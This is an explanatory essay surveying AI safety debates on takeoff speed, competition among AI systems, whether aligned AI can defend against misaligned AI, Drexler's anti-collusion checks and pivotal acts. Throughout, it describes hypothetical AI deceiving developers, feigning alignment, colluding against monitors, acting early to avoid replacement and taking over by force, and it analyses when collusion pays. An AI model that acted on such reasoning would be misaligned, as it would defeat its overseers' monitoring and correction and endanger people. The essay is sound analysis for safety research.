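Carl Shulman, who had taken part in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, complained that readers thought these stories were gentler than they are. When an article in Vox described the measurement story as one of human irrelevance, Shulman replied that in both stories AI ends up with military force that people cannot overcome, even if they unite. Christiano similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would be unable to reverse course, because they would have no alternative to the AI systems they depended on and the systems would be able to stop them. Almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, he said, would be AIs that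 didn't want to go back.

Christiano's influence-seekers are a problem for anyone who hopes that aligned AI will restrain misaligned AI. He compares attempts to suppress them to an immune system, and argues that these attempts work only while the suppressors can outthink the influence-seekers. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the suppressors will have to be mostly AI too, and training could make some of them seek influence. Giving more power to systems that seem honest rewards the ones that are best at seeming honest. How serious this is depends on how often training produces influence-seekers, which Christiano says he doesn't know.

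### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) raises a similar fear in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, based on competition between AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies adapt them to different jobs, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

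Hendrycks gives the example of companies that tell their AI never to break the law, while less responsible competitors tell theirs not to get caught. An AI that only has to avoid getting caught has more options, so it will tend to do better and others will copy it. Companies will also check their AI's work carefully at first but stop after months or years without a mistake, and any that still insist on human oversight will lose to competitors that don't.

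He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if no one designs them that way and they have no selfish motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts it as selfish behaviour when AI helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

This argument challenges the optimists more directly than one about speed does. Hendrycks says that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. In his optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, one trustworthy laboratory dominates the market and designs nearly all human-level AI to be safe. Barak thinks a world with many powerful actors is safer than one with a single superintelligence, whereas Hendrycks sees competition between those actors as the source of the danger.

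Selection doesn't have to favour selfishness, though. Customers, courts and regulators also affect which AI systems spread, and people have bred dogs to be friendly for thousands of years. If a company loses more money than it gains by breaking the law, law-abiding AI will do better. Hendrycks himself proposes constraints on AI and institutions that encourage cooperation. He also argues that AI could go through many generations in minutes, but competing for customers takes much longer than copying a program. His argument is strongest for a later stage, when AI systems mostly deal with each other and build their own successors, and people no longer choose which ones survive.

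### A fast takeoff that people might survive

A camp's name is a poor guide to what a person in it expects. The commenter who drew up the three camps put Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, among those who worry about a gradual takeoff, but Greenblatt's estimates of speed would fit the fast camp. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance that it would within eight. His median estimate was that algorithms would improve by five or six orders of magnitude within a year of full automation, which is like having 100,000 to a million times as much computing power.

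A commenter replying in the discussion of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, presumably Greenblatt again, gives about a 55% chance that a software-only intelligence explosion is feasible. In such an explosion, AI would improve faster and faster through better algorithms, without more chips. The commenter adds that this wouldn't make the takeoff arbitrarily fast.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt wrote that winning a war against a rogue AI "seems potentially doable", even if the AI is substantially more capable than people. He said the chance of success depends heavily on which AI systems the defenders can use, since their own might be misaligned. He guessed that defence isn't at a substantial disadvantage at the limits of technology, although it might require extreme measures.

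The reply with the 55% estimate also included the earlier point that six months might be long enough to win a war, but it didn't specify which side would win. Defenders with aligned AI could win in that time, but so could a rogue AI at von Neumann's level, before any superintelligence existed. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because giving it ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips.

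A misaligned AI may not be free to choose the best moment to attack. In the interview, Greenblatt said that waiting could give it more resources and a better chance of success. But he said it might act early because developers could otherwise replace it with a newer model that had different goals. Rapid progress in safety research could also force it to hurry. Defenders would have a better chance against an AI that had to attack before it was ready.

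### Doom in slow motion

Yudkowsky thinks a slow disaster would probably be invisible to people. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, told Yudkowsky that "slow motion doom" was a real possibility, because AI might prioritize its chance of winning over winning quickly, as the Go program AlphaGo did.

Yudkowsky agreed that AI would take its time, but said it would use that time to hide its hostile actions. It might raise its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999% before it attacked. People would notice nothing until everyone died within about three seconds. The doom would be slow only in that people might be doomed for a week without knowing it.

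Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI would start plotting before it realised that it should hide this from its developers, which might give them some warning. Once the AI learned to hide its plotting, he expected them to congratulate themselves on their latest fix. Tallinn saw no obvious flaw in the scenario and wanted others to challenge it. Yudkowsky admitted that he might be biased towards neat scenarios, and that trouble could start earlier and more chaotically.

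His scenario is most plausible if no other AI is nearly as capable. He says an AI would act sooner if it expected people to switch on a competing superintelligence. In the world Christiano expects, competitors would always be on the way, and some of them might notice what the AI was doing. But Christiano's influence-seekers also behave well until they would gain more by stopping, so neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky would find a long quiet period very reassuring.

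### What "fast" and "slow" mean now

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares people's views of takeoff by how quickly they expect physical technology to improve. She supposes that by 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years' worth of progress those fields would make in each calendar year, measured at the average pace of the last 20 years.

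On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months, with little visible effect on physical technology. It then takes months, weeks or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries. Two centuries of progress in six months would be a rate of 400 years of progress per calendar year, and the same progress in a week would be a rate of over 10,000.

On the slow view, AI also accelerates its own improvement, but it has to automate the physical side of AI production as well as the research. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years of automated science. One critic of Barak's essay expected superintelligence to compress about 100 years of technological progress into five. Cotra contrasts the fast and slow views with that of many people who aren't worried about AI, who think automating research would speed it up modestly or merely keep it from slowing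 down.

The difference between 20 and 400 matters a great deal for defence. At the lower rate, a developer with a six-month lead would be about ten years ahead in technology. That would be dangerous, but its rivals might still resist. At the higher rate, the same lead would put it 200 years ahead, and Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably be decisive.

The two sides are closer than their names suggest. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo proposed calling both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's positions "fast" and comparing them with Hanson's milder forecast. By 2025, a researcher in the gradual camp could think that a software-only explosion was slightly more likely than not to be feasible. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI can keep accelerating without new factories, and whether the most dangerous period would last for months or years.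 But some researchers, including Byrnes as of July 2026, still expect a much more abrupt change.

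## The argument that aligned AI can hold misaligned AI in check

Barak thinks people can survive a hostile superintelligence if far more AI is working against it than for it. He makes this argument in the last point of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, and several researchers challenged it in the comments.

Barak's approach to alignment depends on this argument. He wants AI to comply with detailed written rules instead of acting on its own idea of what is best for humanity. He admits that somebody could write rules telling an AI to do as much harm as possible, but argues that even a superintelligence following them would not necessarily mean doom.

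### Power relative to everyone else

Barak says the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un is probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Two hundred years ago, a country with those weapons might well have ruled the world. Today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

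The same example shows how the argument could fail. In a fast takeoff, the leading developer could be centuries ahead of its rivals, as North Korea would be if it existed in the past, which Barak also imagines. Fear of retaliation also restrains North Korea's rulers, who want to survive, but an AI with hidden copies on many computers might have less to fear.

Barak measures intelligence in units of computing power. He explained in a comment that he isn't thinking of superintelligences as individuals. He assumes that the total intelligence an organisation controls is proportional to its computing power, which people can use for attack, defence, or neutral purposes such as making a profit. The world stays orderly today because defence, policing and safety have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI will make both sides' resources more effective, so Barak expects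 the same order to last as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates.

He also doubts that attackers are short of intelligence. Defenders could often have used more of it, as before Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. He adds that the attackers might have called off these attacks if they had better predicted the results, which mostly didn't serve their aims. This is less comforting when the attacker is an AI, because one that predicts results well would avoid hopeless attacks but would also be good at recognising when an attack would succeed.

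Barak thinks that for the most serious threats, detecting attackers matters even more than blocking them. Someone who wants dangerous information from a chatbot has to get past its refusals only once, but has to evade a monitoring system on every request. One commenter objected that misuse by ordinary customers is a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. Barak replied that he meant the point more broadly, because if most AI systems are aligned and a few are not, somebody will always have to look for those few.

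In the last part of his argument, about the worst attacks, Barak expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort increases. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. Better technology for attackers or defenders would change the effort needed for every level of damage by the same factor. He guesses that killing 99% of people would take at least ten times as much effort as killing 90%, and that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

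### How large an advantage the defenders need

Barak gives no figure for how far ahead the defenders must be, but in a simple model it depends on how much computing power it takes to stop an attack. If it takes k units to stop an attack that uses one unit, the defence holds only if the defenders have more than k times as much computing power as the attackers. This means the attackers' share of the two sides' total has to stay below 1/(k + 1).

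| Cost of defence relative to attack (k) | Attackers' share must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Neutral computing power helps only if somebody can redirect it to defence. Suppose defenders use 10% of the world's computing power and k is 100. Defence then succeeds only if attackers hold less than 0.1% of the world's total, even though most of the rest is neutral. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

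The model also implies that when k is 100, it isn't enough for 99% of the defenders' AI to be aligned. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 units to the attackers' one, which is ten times what they need. If 1% of the defenders' AI turns out to be misaligned and changes sides, the attackers have 11 units and the defenders 990. The ratio falls from 1,000 to 90, which is below 100, so the defence fails.

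Real conflicts are more complicated than this model. The value of k differs between kinds of attack and changes as technology improves, and defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore. Computing power also can't replace vaccine factories or soldiers. But the model helps show that the two sides disagree mostly about how large k is and how much computing power hostile AI will control.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has defended a more optimistic version of the claim in public debates. He argues that an AI built only to disable a dangerous AI would beat it if both had the same resources, because the defender would be specialised. In the model, this means that k is below one. That is plausible if the defender can find the hostile system and attack it directly, but much less plausible if the hostile system has already released a germ,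 because the defenders then have to protect billions of people.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barak presents his view as a rejection of Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear bombs might have been a black ball if anyone could make one from materials in an ordinary shop.

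Bostrom used "default" to mean a world like today's, in which governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people would use a black ball if they had one. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition.

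Barak rejects Bostrom's argument for two reasons. As long as aligned superintelligences dominate, he expects them to discover any dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. His example of such a technology is SILEX, which enriches uranium with lasers and could make nuclear weapons cheaper. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which mobilised quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and enforced harsh restrictions.

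One reader replied that the pandemic measures worked only because the virus wasn't deadlier. The reader added that the response cost far more than creating such a pandemic would, and used up political goodwill that governments may need next time. A commenter on Barak's own blog asked whether the number of people one evil person can kill has risen throughout history as technology has advanced. If so, superintelligence would make it rise much faster.

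Barak and Bostrom may disagree less than Barak suggests. Bostrom allows that a civilisation could survive by becoming much better at preventing attacks. A world where aligned AI dominates and watches for dangerous activity everywhere would have done this. It is less clear whether people could build such a system in time or tolerate the surveillance. Barak himself worries that AI will make it much easier for governments to spy on people and control them.

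### When defence costs more than a hundred times as much

Greenblatt used the example of mirror bacteria to test Barak's argument. In the comments on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he guessed that about 50 expert biologists who wanted to cause as much damage as possible could in principle build the bacteria if nobody stopped them. He thought the bacteria would most likely kill the majority of people, with a substantial chance of killing more than 95%. He later explained that he was picturing experts with ten years and plenty of money, but that superhuman AI might need less time.

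Another participant thought this was false unless the attackers could make repeated attempts, and expected people to find countermeasures. Greenblatt asked what people would do when most large plants died. He thought antibiotics might keep people alive for a while, but that the loss of crops would be a bigger problem. The participant still found the scenario implausible, but agreed there were probably easier ways to cause a similar disaster.

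Barak replied that the advantage of attack over defence isn't infinite. If 50 experts were trying to cause as much damage as possible and 5,000 were trying to foresee and prevent it, he thought "we have a good shot". In an extreme case, governments could hand out gas masks and keep people at home for weeks or months while the experts worked on a solution.

Barak's example has a ratio of 100 to one, which Greenblatt doubted would be enough. He thought it would plausibly take more than 5,000 experts to keep deaths from well-designed mirror bacteria below 30%, so if 50 experts could make the bacteria, k could be "well over 100". He added that keeping people at home would not help much against mirror bacteria and might make things worse.

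They also disagreed about the top of the S-shaped curve. Barak had guessed that killing 99% of people would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt thought it would be about twice as hard. More importantly, a hostile AI may not need to kill everyone. Suppose it controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of what its opponents have. The opponents are left with about 0.05% of the original total, which is half of what the AI has. The AI could then outgrow them and perhaps kill the survivors later. Greenblatt said killing 90% of people or fewer might be enough for a takeover.

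Barak ended the exchange by saying he wasn't a biologist and found such scenarios very hard to argue about. He wasn't sure that intelligence was the limiting factor for either side. He agreed that an attack killing 90% of people was not very reassuring, and said he had only meant to explain the shape of the curve.

This leaves a serious gap in his argument, because he never said how the defenders would cope if k were several hundred. But Greenblatt's figures are guesses too, and he limited them to "some intermediate period of technological development". He is more hopeful about defence at the limits of technology. He also noted that American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop a group from making mirror bacteria. Stopping an attack early can take far fewer resources than surviving it, so k depends on when the defenders act.

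### Many chances to fail

In another comment on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the commenter who expected a century of progress in five years argued that even a favourable ratio of aligned to misaligned AI might not save people. That much progress would include many very lethal technologies, and aligned AI would need enough warning to find a defence against every one. The commenter's examples included biological weapons, mirror bacteria, tiny robots and, more speculatively, a physics experiment that destroys the vacuum of space. People have survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls.

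If ten dangerous technologies arrive and the defenders have a 95% chance of handling each one, their chance of handling all ten is only about 60%. To have a 90% chance of handling all ten, they need about a 99% chance with each. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If the same strong defence would stop most of the attacks, their chance of handling all ten is higher.

Having more possible threats also raises the effective value of k, because an attacker can put everything into the most promising weapon while the defenders have to prepare for all of them. If there are ten possible weapons and each needs a separate defence that takes ten times the resources of the attack, the defenders need 100 times the attacker's resources.

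Barak thought the commenter was claiming that the ratio was infinite, and saw no reason it would be. He repeated that he was not promising a good outcome. He was imagining an imbalance like the one between the United States and North Korea, rather than the near-equality in nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia.

The commenter answered that the ratio could be finite and still too high. If people in 1825 had learned that an asteroid was heading for Earth, they could not have deflected it within a few years, even though doing so is possible in principle. For some technologies, the only effective defence might be mass surveillance to stop anyone from using them. The commenter asked to be told of any serious mistake in this reasoning, but Barak did not reply.

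The asteroid example is a good reply to Barak's claim that aligned AI would discover dangerous technologies first, because an early warning is useful only if the defenders can act on it in time. But the commenter also assumes that defensive technology won't keep up. A century of progress in five years would include better vaccines, sensors and software as well as better weapons. Whether defenses or weapons improve faster probably differs by field, so neither side can settle the question with a general argument.

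### Who controls the computing power

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and helped write *AI 2027*, accepted more of Barak's reasoning than the other critics did. He agreed that the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably false. He also thought things would probably be fine if many projects and countries reached superintelligence in parallel and most of their systems were aligned at any given time, but he didn't expect either condition to hold.

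Kokotajlo expected a much higher concentration of power. He also thought misaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI. Companies that aligned their systems would move more slowly and accept somewhat worse performance, so the most powerful AI at any moment would be misaligned. In the model, the attackers would then have most of the computing power, and the defence would fail even if k were one.

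Barak mostly agreed with his critics about the concentration of power. One commenter asked him to imagine a company that grew to 95% of the American economy and gave its employees a drug that let them think orders of magnitude faster. The commenter argued that this company would control the government, and feared that a single AI project with many near-identical superintelligences would be able to do the same. Barak replied that these were good points and that anti-trust laws exist for a reason. He also said in the comments that control of computing power would be crucial, and that he hoped it would stay with organisations that are at least somewhat responsive to the public.

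Barak was less convinced that the leading systems would be misaligned. He thinks AI has to be aligned to be useful, so companies will have a financial reason to spend more on alignment. Kokotajlo asked how this would apply to an AI that only pretends to be aligned, since it would be very useful, or at least seem so, until it was too late. Another participant suggested that such an AI might even be more useful than other misaligned AI, because it would have worked out that being helpful is the best way to gain power. Barak didn't respond to this.

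Customers have a strong reason to avoid AI that visibly misbehaves, so Barak is probably right about failures that people notice. His argument doesn't cover the hidden failures that Kokotajlo asked about. It also conflicts somewhat with his first point in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, which is that markets adapt too slowly to make AI safe on their own.

One commenter also questioned whether a world with many superintelligences would stay balanced, because each developer would be tempted to take risks, such as letting its AI improve itself, to beat the others. The commenter thought a few things might keep the peace, such as alliances among aligned systems, fear of mutual destruction, or some technology for making unbreakable agreements. But the commenter asked for a good argument that any of them would work, and nobody in the thread supplied one.

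### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler also thinks that people can use AI to protect themselves from AI. While Barak hopes that most superintelligences will be aligned, Drexler thinks people could get reliable work out of superintelligent systems without trusting any of them. He says he described the idea around 1990 to Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers usually imagine a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed thinking about AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task. Developing new AI would be one of these tasks, so progress could still be very fast. Together, the services could do everything people want from an AGI, but no single system would need to do it all or have long-term plans of its own.

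*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay Drexler published in January 2025, describes how this could work for a large project. Several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised systems then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitor the work and report to people. Drexler compares this to how human organisations accomplish things that no single person could.

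Barak's model works only if the defenders' AI is aligned. In Drexler's model, an AI system trying to deceive people would have to get its plan past many other systems assigned to find faults in the plan. The danger is that those systems might join in the deception.

### When AI systems would collude

Drexler answered this worry in a section of his 2019 report and again in 2022, in an essay called "Applying superintelligence without collusion". He accepts that AI systems might cooperate against people under some conditions. But he thinks developers can choose other conditions, and that they often have practical reasons to do so anyway. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out the conditions in pairs:

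| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Why developers might want the second |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems are involved | Many systems are involved | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Some systems can succeed without the rest | One defector can spoil the plan | Several critics catch more mistakes |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Proposers and critics have opposite jobs |
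| Any system can talk to any other | Information moves through a few controlled channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| They make repeated decisions and can see what the others do | They make single decisions and see little | Fixed models give stable results |
| They all know the situation they are in | Each knows only part of it | Training can focus on what the task requires |

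These conditions resemble the ones that make human conspiracies hard. Members of a price-fixing cartel can punish a member who cheats, but only if they can tell who it was and expect to deal with each other again. An AI system that makes one decision without knowing what the others are doing can't rely on punishment to deter them from cheating.

One reader of the 2022 essay thought larger groups might make collusion easier, since dictators keep their inner circles small to stop a rebel from finding enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that developers can deliberately make AI systems differ from each other more than people do. The dictator example is useful mainly for its contrast with deception, because a coup needs only some of the inner circle, whereas a deception fails if one critic exposes it.

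The argument is strongest for checking answers. If ten critics examine a deceptive plan and each independently has a 20% chance of exposing it, at least one will expose it about 89% of the time. But if the critics are copies that all miss the same things, the chance is still only 20%.

### Copies and coalitions

The objection that many copies may count as a single actor most weakens the argument that aligned AI can hold misaligned AI in check. Kokotajlo expects one to five companies to have one to three leading models each, with about a million copies running. By his count, about ten minds would then decide almost everything.

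If the same mistake in training makes a million copies of a defending model misaligned, they could all stop defending in the same situation without ever communicating. In the earlier example, a well-prepared defence failed after 1% of it changed sides, and copies of one flawed model could easily make up much more than 1% of a defence.

The participant who expected different companies' AI to have different values gave the example of training on text that AI has written for that purpose. Such differences would help if they affected the flaws that matter. But the strongest models all learn from much of the same human writing, so they may share some flaws.

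Drexler accepts that copies can be a problem, and says a system of checks should sometimes treat many copies of a model as a single source of information. He also suggests that developers could deny copies a shared clock, so they can't synchronize their actions, and could run a saved copy through the same situation repeatedly to see whether it ever behaves deceptively. He points out that a plan to align one superintelligence and trust it completely depends even more heavily on a single mind.

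Yudkowsky objects that if 20 AIs much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating with each other, it is arrogant to expect people to prevent it. Each AI could predict how the others think, so it could tell which of them would keep an agreement. People couldn't predict the AIs nearly as well, so they couldn't join the agreement on the same terms. Yudkowsky says that if people did understand an AI that well, they could bargain with it directly and wouldn't need the other 19.

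One participant replied that misaligned AIs would be rivals. If each wanted to rearrange the world in its own way, it would have no more reason to side with another AI than with people. Any alliance would end as soon as one member was strong enough to betray the rest. Another participant answered that two such AIs would still rather overthrow humanity and toss a coin for control of the world than let people switch them both off.

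This disagreement depends on whether an AI expects to gain more by joining a plot against people than by exposing it. Suppose two AIs each value control of the world at 1 and being switched off at 0. They consider a plot that has a probability p of succeeding, after which they will toss a coin for control, so each expects to gain p/2. Either could instead expose the other and keep working for people, which it values at r. It will join the plot only if p/2 is greater than r.

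If r is 0.1, an AI will join a plot with a 90% chance of success, which is worth 0.45 to it, but not one with a 10% chance, which is worth 0.05. Drexler's conditions are ways of lowering p. Yudkowsky expects p to be high for systems that are much smarter than people, whatever precautions people take. The calculation also shows that AIs don't have to share any goals to collude, so giving them different goals isn't enough by itself.

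Drexler asked his critics to state their assumptions. He argued that anyone who dismisses the whole approach needs "something like a theorem" to show that collusion is inevitable, whereas he only has to find an arrangement that prevents it. This is a fair reply to people who say that superintelligences will always collude, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide whether a particular arrangement is safe. As a reader pointed out, people also need to know how likely each approach is to work.

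Isolation may be especially hard to maintain. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages and took part in an attack together. One researcher who found Drexler's case convincing still thought the approach required careful design and a large number of systems, and agreed with Yudkowsky that collusion between only two unrestricted systems becomes almost certain as they grow more intelligent.

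### Using weaker AI to prepare

Yudkowsky conceded that people might keep fairly weak AGI systems from cooperating. He then asked what those systems could do to stop somebody else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler answered that AI with limited goals could still be extremely good at engineering, planning and simulated attacks. People could use it to build what he calls a defensively stable world before any hostile superintelligence exists. Because the defenders would move first, they could gather as many physical resources as they liked and limit what later opponents could get. A stronger AI could then plan freely, but "with limited effect".

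Yudkowsky preferred a different plan, although he expected it to fail too. He would build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, and shut the project down if the AI ever started thinking about minds. AIs that check each other for deception have to be good at thinking about minds and deception, the abilities he would least want a misaligned AI to have.

Drexler's answer would also help Barak's argument. If defenders can prepare for years, they may not need to match every attack as it happens, and k could be much lower by the time it matters. But this requires governments and companies to spend heavily against a threat that hasn't appeared yet. It also requires careful developers to have strong AI well before careless ones do. One reader doubted this, and guessed that building a set of limited systems first would take at least 100 times the resources that were going into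 general ones.

### What Barak and Drexler have changed

Barak has not withdrawn the argument about relative power, but his writing in 2026 puts more weight on whether the defenders' AI can be trusted. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he says that alignment research has concentrated on how one model behaves in one conversation. He wants it to cover monitoring and aligning systems with a vast number of agents. This partly answers his critics, since a large force of defenders is useful only if its members stay aligned when they work together.

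He also says current alignment isn't good enough for people to hand the remaining research over to AI. He wants methods that turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend. As in 2025, he doesn't think that only one clever idea is missing. In July 2026 he published *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, based on a lecture about how things might go wrong. He still begins it by saying that AI could quite possibly bring a golden age.

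Drexler has had to adapt his proposal to language models. His 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model that could write about almost anything and so didn't look much like a narrow service. Drexler now suggests that language models can play the different roles in his system, such as proposer, critic and planner. This makes the system much easier to build, but it also brings back the problem of copies, because one model playing ten roles may have the same blind spot in all of them.

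Drexler has continued to question whether AI would have the motives his critics fear. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he says that people's intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved, and that AI differs from these in ways that change what to expect by default. If he is right, collusion should be less common. But people can give AI harmful goals on purpose, and a system with no desires of its own might still pursue them.

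*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* takes this into account. Drexler writes that guaranteeing an AI's good behaviour would not be enough, because careless or malicious people could build something dangerous with it. He thinks lasting safety requires "stable defense". AI would help people design it by searching for the best military strategies on both sides in simulated war games. By May 2025, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he was also warning governments not to bet the future on winning an AI arms race. He thought the uncertainties about AI and its military uses were so great that countries would be safer if they cooperated to keep the situation stable.

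## What a defence would have to do

Barak's ratios compare how much computing power each side has, but a large advantage helps little if the defenders aren't allowed to use it or start too late. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop hostile ones because attack may be easier than defence, the defenders' resources are limited, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act. To stop some threats, the defenders would have to prevent anyone from building a hostile AGI.

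The problem of trusting a defensive AI is hard to avoid. An AI that guards a country's networks might conclude that it has to disable a data centre abroad within the hour. If officials have to approve this first, the AI may act too late. If it can act without approval, the country has allowed an AI to attack foreign property on its own judgement, and a misaligned AI would ask for the same permission.

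A passage that Max Ra discussed in a comment on Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AI lists some advantages of hostile AGIs. They can steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also don't need many different people to agree before they act. Byrnes adds that LeCun's hope of using good AI against bad AI assumes that somebody knows how to build a powerful good one, which may not be true.

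Byrnes thought better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to solve these problems. He saw only drastic remedies. People could use force to stop anyone from creating AGI. They could let friendly AGIs defend the world without being corrigible, so people could no longer correct them or switch them off. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe.

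He considered all of these unlikely. Safe AGI that is powerful enough may be too hard to build, responsible people may refuse to use it aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous. Defenders that nobody can correct would not have to wait for approval, but any mistake in their goals would be permanent. Building the defences after a catastrophe would work only if people survive it and still have AI they can trust.

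### When striking first beats defending

Using force to keep others from building AGI is an example of what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. A common illustration is an aligned AI releasing tiny machines that destroy the chips other AI projects need. Some people use the term for taking permanent control of the world, while others use it for only preventing any rival AI from taking control for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier.

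Eli Tyre, a writer on LessWrong, thinks a pivotal act would be necessary only if some way of fighting favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if an AI could prepare for it with few resources or in secret.

Nuclear weapons meet only part of this description. They strongly favour the attacker, but building them requires scarce uranium and complicated factories, so other countries have had a chance to limit their spread to about nine states. Governments would have no such chance with an equally destructive weapon that cost a few hundred dollars to develop.

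To explain what it means to favour the more intelligent side, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones. One scores 150 on some scale of intelligence and the other 100. Tyre asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to make the fight even. If a few are enough, defenders who start with most of the world's factories are fairly safe. If ten times as many would still lose, fighting an opponent that is even slightly smarter is hopeless. The resources needed for defence would then depend on how far ahead the attacker was, and no fixed ratio of computing power could guarantee safety.

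Tyre thinks the conditions for a first strike probably hold, because an attacker can choose the kind of fighting that suits it best. Even if defence is easier when the first AI scientists appear, the next generation of AI may bring new weapons within months. And if no sudden attack would work, a more intelligent AI could spend years getting rich through trading and better products until it also had more resources.

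A reader objected that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to overwhelm it. Tyre was unsure about this, but suggested that attackers usually want to conquer a country rather than destroy it, and that an AI trying to eliminate every future competitor might behave differently.

Another reader thought that defenders might be able to wait a little longer than Tyre suggests, and act once they can tell that an AI is hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. This requires a reliable way to recognise hostile AI and a takeoff slow enough to leave time to act. Neither is certain, but a defender who can wait doesn't have to attack projects that may be harmless.

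### When everyone has an obedient AGI

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that solving alignment might not remove the danger of a first strike. He expects developers to build AGI that follows the orders of whoever is in charge, because that is probably easier than building AGI that shares humanity's values and because the people in charge will like having the power.

He doubts that the first of them would carry out a pivotal act. In a fairly slow takeoff, their AGI would have to rely on ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects and then watching for new ones. These methods might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try them. AGIs that can improve themselves would then spread until someone told one to hide, improve itself and take over.

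Better network security wouldn't be enough to stop such an AGI. It could build robot factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, and wait until it had a weapon that would work. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, played only once. They would all be better off if nobody attacked, but each has a reason to attack before somebody else does.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people or governments have such an AGI. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. The chance of ten years passing without an attack is then 95% if there are five of them and 37% if there are a hundred.

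One reader objected that Herd's argument contradicts itself. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act is feasible, because it is just a successful first attack. If a pivotal act is too hard, no attacker can keep rivals from building new AI either. The reply was that an attack could succeed and still kill many people, so careful people might keep putting it off until the worst person with an AGI acted instead.

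This reply works only if attack is much easier than defence, and another reader doubted that it was outside biotechnology. Others expected superhuman advisers to warn every leader that the contest would end in disaster. Herd didn't think any of the suggestions solved the problem. He concluded that a handful of governments with AGI might survive for a while but not indefinitely. His remaining hope was that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, agree to stop others from building more, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments over.

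### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that AI companies shouldn't plan pivotal acts. Dozens of people had argued to him for such acts. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely let other projects continue, one of those would eventually build an unsafe version. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

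Critch accepts the danger and agrees that somebody has to stop unsafe projects. But he thinks the conclusion wrongly assumes that the company has to do this alone. Well before the company has AGI, it will probably have AI with other surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those people could help bring in regulation.

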